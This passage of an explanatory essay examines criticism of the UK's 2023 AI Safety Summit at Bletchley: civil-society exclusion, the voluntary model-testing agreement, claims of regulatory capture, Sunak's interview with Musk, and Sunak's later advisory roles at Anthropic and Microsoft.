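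The two systems are also connected, because Britain mostly tests American models. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In July a House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, as the Oxford Martin School reported in *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). If Washington did forbid sharing, the promises American companies made at Bletchley would be worth little, even if the companies wanted to keep them.

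## Did the summit serve the leading AI companies?

Many campaigners, academics and smaller technology firms thought the summit suited the companies it was meant to keep in check. They argued that the guest list favoured companies, that talk of existential risk drew attention away from present harms, and that voluntary testing gave the companies what they wanted. They called the result regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant for them. The companies clearly had more access to ministers than most of their critics did, but capture is harder to show because the summit produced almost no rules.

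### The open letter of 30 October

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter that called the event "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data organised the letter with Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online, and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions. The press release, Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (2023), lists the main signatories, including American, European and international union federations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and academics.

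The TUC published the letter in full. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They instead gave examples of present harms, such as an algorithm that fires a worker or a lender that judges applicants by postcode. They also complained that a handful of big companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

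The signatories' one demand was that a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm should have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and afterwards. They did not ask for any particular law. That probably helped so many different groups to sign, but it left no clear way to tell whether the government had listened.

### Who was invited

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 bodies from academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations. Companies were therefore a minority, but most of the 46 were universities, think tanks and research institutes, and few were groups that campaign for people whom AI has harmed. Two signatories of the open letter, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, received invitations, but no trade union did, although unemployment was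 one of the topics discussed.

Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Thirty-four were technology companies, 18 of them large and established. Some smaller companies felt as excluded as the campaigners. In The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK's AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), the investor Ekaterina Almasque called the exclusion of many AI start-ups "disappointing". Hector Zenil, who founded a healthcare start-up, warned that the event would be a "misleading marketing exercise" if a few corporations dominated it.

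A list of names cannot show who spoke in the smaller meetings. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, attended both days and addressed government leaders and company executives on the second. She told them that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room" (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies noted that most civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library instead.

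The gathering at the library was part of the AI Fringe, a week of public talks. Donelan gave a speech on its first day, and Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public, who made seven recommendations at the end of the week. The government had also spoken beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy. Critics therefore had some chance to be heard, but mostly outside the negotiations.

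Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said in October that the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting of about 100 people (UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023)). Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief, made a broader defence of the summit for the Blavatnik School of Government. He conceded that a hundred or so people could not represent everyone with a stake in AI, but found a wide range of expert views there. He also thought the alternative was no summit, since nobody else had offered to hold a better one. These are good reasons for a short guest list, though they don't explain why a list of 120 names included Sony and Salesforce but no trade union.

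### Existential risk and present harms

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms could be about the public or governments. For the public, the evidence is against it. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Participants saw different portrayals of AI's risks, and their concern about present harms stayed high even after dramatic warnings. The University of Zurich described the study, published in 2025, as the first systematic evidence on the question.

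YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, a British poll from the week of the summit, also fits this finding. In it, 18% of Britons said AI first made them think of risks to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. Those figures had barely changed since May, despite months of alarming headlines.

But the critics worried mainly about where officials directed their attention, which neither the experiments nor the poll measured. Alexandra Reeve Givens runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American group that attended the summit. In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, she said the narrow focus might distract from the urgent need to address AI's existing effects on people's rights. Martin, who defended the summit, had much the same worry about how governments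 divide limited effort.

The British government's next steps only partly support this. A parliamentary committee criticised the following week's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for new laws, for its lack of AI regulation. Ministers proposed no legislation on either present harms or extinction risk, which a general reluctance to regulate explains better than distraction does.

Some critics went further and suspected that technology bosses exaggerated distant dangers to hide the problems they were already causing. That may be true of some, but the companies disagreed about the dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction, whereas Meta sent Nick Clegg and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, to argue that the dangers were relatively mild. The Guardian also reported Meta's view, under a headline in which Clegg compared the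 clamour over AI to the "moral panic" about video games in the 1980s.

### Voluntary testing

The companies' agreement to let governments test their next models had no legal force, and some attendees immediately objected to this. Kak welcomed independent testing but called the consensus "fragile" until lawmakers wrote it into regulation. She asked why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt profits, and what would happen if a test found a danger.

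Seven organisations and five individual experts who attended had made a similar case the day before, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". They wanted laws to require independent tests at every stage, make someone liable when things go wrong, and let regulators impose penalties. They said safety rules had not prevented innovation in the car, aircraft and medicine industries.

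Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, defended the outcome. He argued in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the testing agreement, the new institute and the promise of further summits would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes" two weeks earlier. He expected that voluntary arrangements could quickly become legal requirements in the United States and Europe.

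Ritchie and colleagues record that Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on companies that develop powerful AI. He later became Britain's technology secretary but did not introduce any. The critics were right that a voluntary scheme could last a long time.

It is less clear whether the companies wanted that outcome. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that their readiness to sign up to a risk-based approach "set off red flags" for her. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk had publicly asked governments to create AI regulators, and the summit gave them less regulation than they had said they wanted. They may have been sincere, or may have judged that asking carried little risk.

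### Regulatory capture

"Regulatory capture" referred to two different ideas. One was that big companies invite regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. The other was that they offer promises so that governments will not regulate at all. These ideas need separate evidence, because the first predicts burdensome rules and the second predicts none.

The best evidence that the companies influenced the summit concerns its agenda. The heads of three leading AI companies suggested to Sunak in May 2023 that Britain could lead a summit, a month before he announced one. Scientific American also noted that the summit's term "frontier AI" resembled the name of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on the guest list. The resemblance is weak evidence because academics also used the term. The May meeting is stronger evidence, though Sunak had his own political reasons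 for wanting a summit.

Kak was more concerned with the companies' economic power. She told the delegates that they were treating ever-larger models as inevitable, even though these need chips, cloud computing and data that only a few firms control. A policy built around the biggest models could therefore strengthen those firms even if none had lobbied for it. Frank reported that delegates were sceptical of openly released models, which developers cannot withdraw after someone finds a dangerous capability, and that they seemed to be thinking almost entirely of Meta's Llama 2. Restrictions on such models would hurt Meta and help companies that keep their models closed, so the companies did not share a single interest that the summit could serve.

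Martin accepted that capture was a danger and thought the government had handled it "reasonably well". He argued that the government needed to work with the firms that were investing billions, but that Britain would gain nothing from preserving the dominance of American and Chinese technology giants.

Sunak's record on other technology laws is mixed. In its notes to the King's Speech, his government described a data protection bill as "co-designed with industry, for industry", a phrase that Connected by Data quoted with some disbelief. The bill never became law. In 2024 it passed a digital markets act that affects AI companies, after what Politico called a "delicate balancing act" between lobbyists. His government seems to have been friendly to business and to have listened closely to large companies, without always doing what they asked.

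### The Guardian's opinion columns

*AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), a log of press coverage kept by the open letter's organisers, lists three Guardian items among its 39 online entries, more than for any other publication. All three have web addresses in the paper's opinion section, dated 31 October, 1 November and 16 November. The first and last addresses closely resemble two headlines on Connected by Data's other list, *Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit appears slick* and *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, so those two articles were almost certainly opinion pieces.

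The log is a campaign's record of its own success, and it is imprecise. Its heading gives the dates 30 October to 6 November, but the last Guardian item is from ten days later. The organisers described the items as "mostly" referring to the letter, so any one of the three Guardian items may not mention it. They also had no reason to record articles that ignored or disagreed with them, so the Guardian's news pages may have covered the letter even though the log lists no news report from the paper.

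The log shows that the Guardian's opinion section published work that the letter's organisers were glad to claim. But the story went first to the Financial Times, and the log also includes the Daily Mail, Sky News and the BBC's evening bulletins.

Other writers cite two more Guardian columns, both about Sunak's interview with Elon Musk, which brings the known opinion pieces to five in 17 days. This is consistent with Sanguinetti and Palomo's earlier observation that the Guardian ran many critical opinion articles on AI. However, the count includes only pieces that other people saved or linked to, and people are more likely to keep a sharp column than a routine news report.

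### Sunak's conversation with Musk

On the evening of 2 November, after the summit closed, Sunak interviewed Musk at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. Villegas (2023) reported in *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach 'a point ...'* that the interview lasted 50 minutes and had an audience of more than 300 business leaders. *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, gave the length as 40 minutes.

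Musk called AI "the most disruptive force in history" and predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed". He said people could still work for personal satisfaction and everyone would have a "universal high income". Sunak replied that work gives people meaning and that AI was better seen as a co-pilot.

Musk said regulation would be annoying but that "having a referee is a good thing". He thought AI would probably be a force for good, though the chance of it going badly was "not zero percent". According to the transcript in Skeptic, an American magazine, he added that governments could achieve a lot without enforcement powers by understanding the models and warning the public. Sunak said he hoped to "do better than that".

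Musk was not a neutral expert, because he had launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. It was one of the ten companies in the testing plan that Sunak had announced that day. Skeptic's partial transcript of the conversation contains no question about xAI.

The arrangements also favoured Musk. A writer for the New Statesman, a left-leaning weekly, reported from the room that the press sat in the back rows on one side and could not ask questions, but the BBC's *'There will come a point when no job is needed'* reported that guests from the technology industry could ask them. Musk's social network, X, had exclusive broadcast rights, and television channels had to take their footage from it. Of that week's events, this one best fits the complaint that the government gave technology companies privileges it denied to others.

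The Guardian had criticised the interview before it took place. *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023) links to a column from 1 November as an example of commentators objecting to Sunak's choice of guest. Gill cites another column, from 3 November, that called the prime minister "more starry-eyed than a SpaceX telescope".

People who disagreed with the Guardian on much else shared its low opinion of Rishi Sunak's interview with Elon Musk. The Spectator Australia's *Elon and Rishi's unseemly love-in* (2023) asked why a prime minister was inviting a foreign billionaire to shape British regulation ahead of parliament. Martin called the interview a "silly decision", and Gill found it "oddly deferential", though both thought the summit itself had succeeded. Frank also judged the summit "a substantive contribution" to AI governance, but suspected that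 the interview was not.

### Sunak's later jobs

Gill cited the Guardian column of 3 November when he mentioned a suggestion that Sunak might want a job in Silicon Valley after politics, like the one Clegg took at Meta. The New Statesman's writer had heard the same theory but thought Sunak was more interested in keeping his current job by using Musk's platform to reach Conservative voters.

Sunak left office in July 2024 and later became a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Both posts were announced in October 2025, according to *Sunak, Rishi*, an official record from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers on new jobs. The posts were part-time and paid, and Sunak said he would give the money to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he had founded with his wife. He told the committee that he would "not personally financially benefit"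 from the Microsoft job, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK's ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* (2025).

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) examines how Rishi Sunak's post at Anthropic relates to his time as prime minister. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to the company, and his only recorded meeting with it was the group discussion of May 2023. Anthropic approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he did as prime minister. It also accepted that he had introduced policies, including the summit and the institute, that "could be seen as beneficial" to such a company. It told him not to lobby the government for Anthropic until July 2026, two years after he left office.

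Sunak's jobs show that two of the companies in the Bletchley testing plan later valued his advice, and that the commentators who had predicted such a move were right. The jobs are poor evidence about his motives in 2023. A minister can favour an industry because he hopes to work in it, even if nobody has promised him a job, and an inquiry into meetings and decisions would not detect that hope. But Sunak had worked in finance, studied at Stanford and praised technology companies long before the summit, so he might have held the same summit and taken the same jobs without any such hope.
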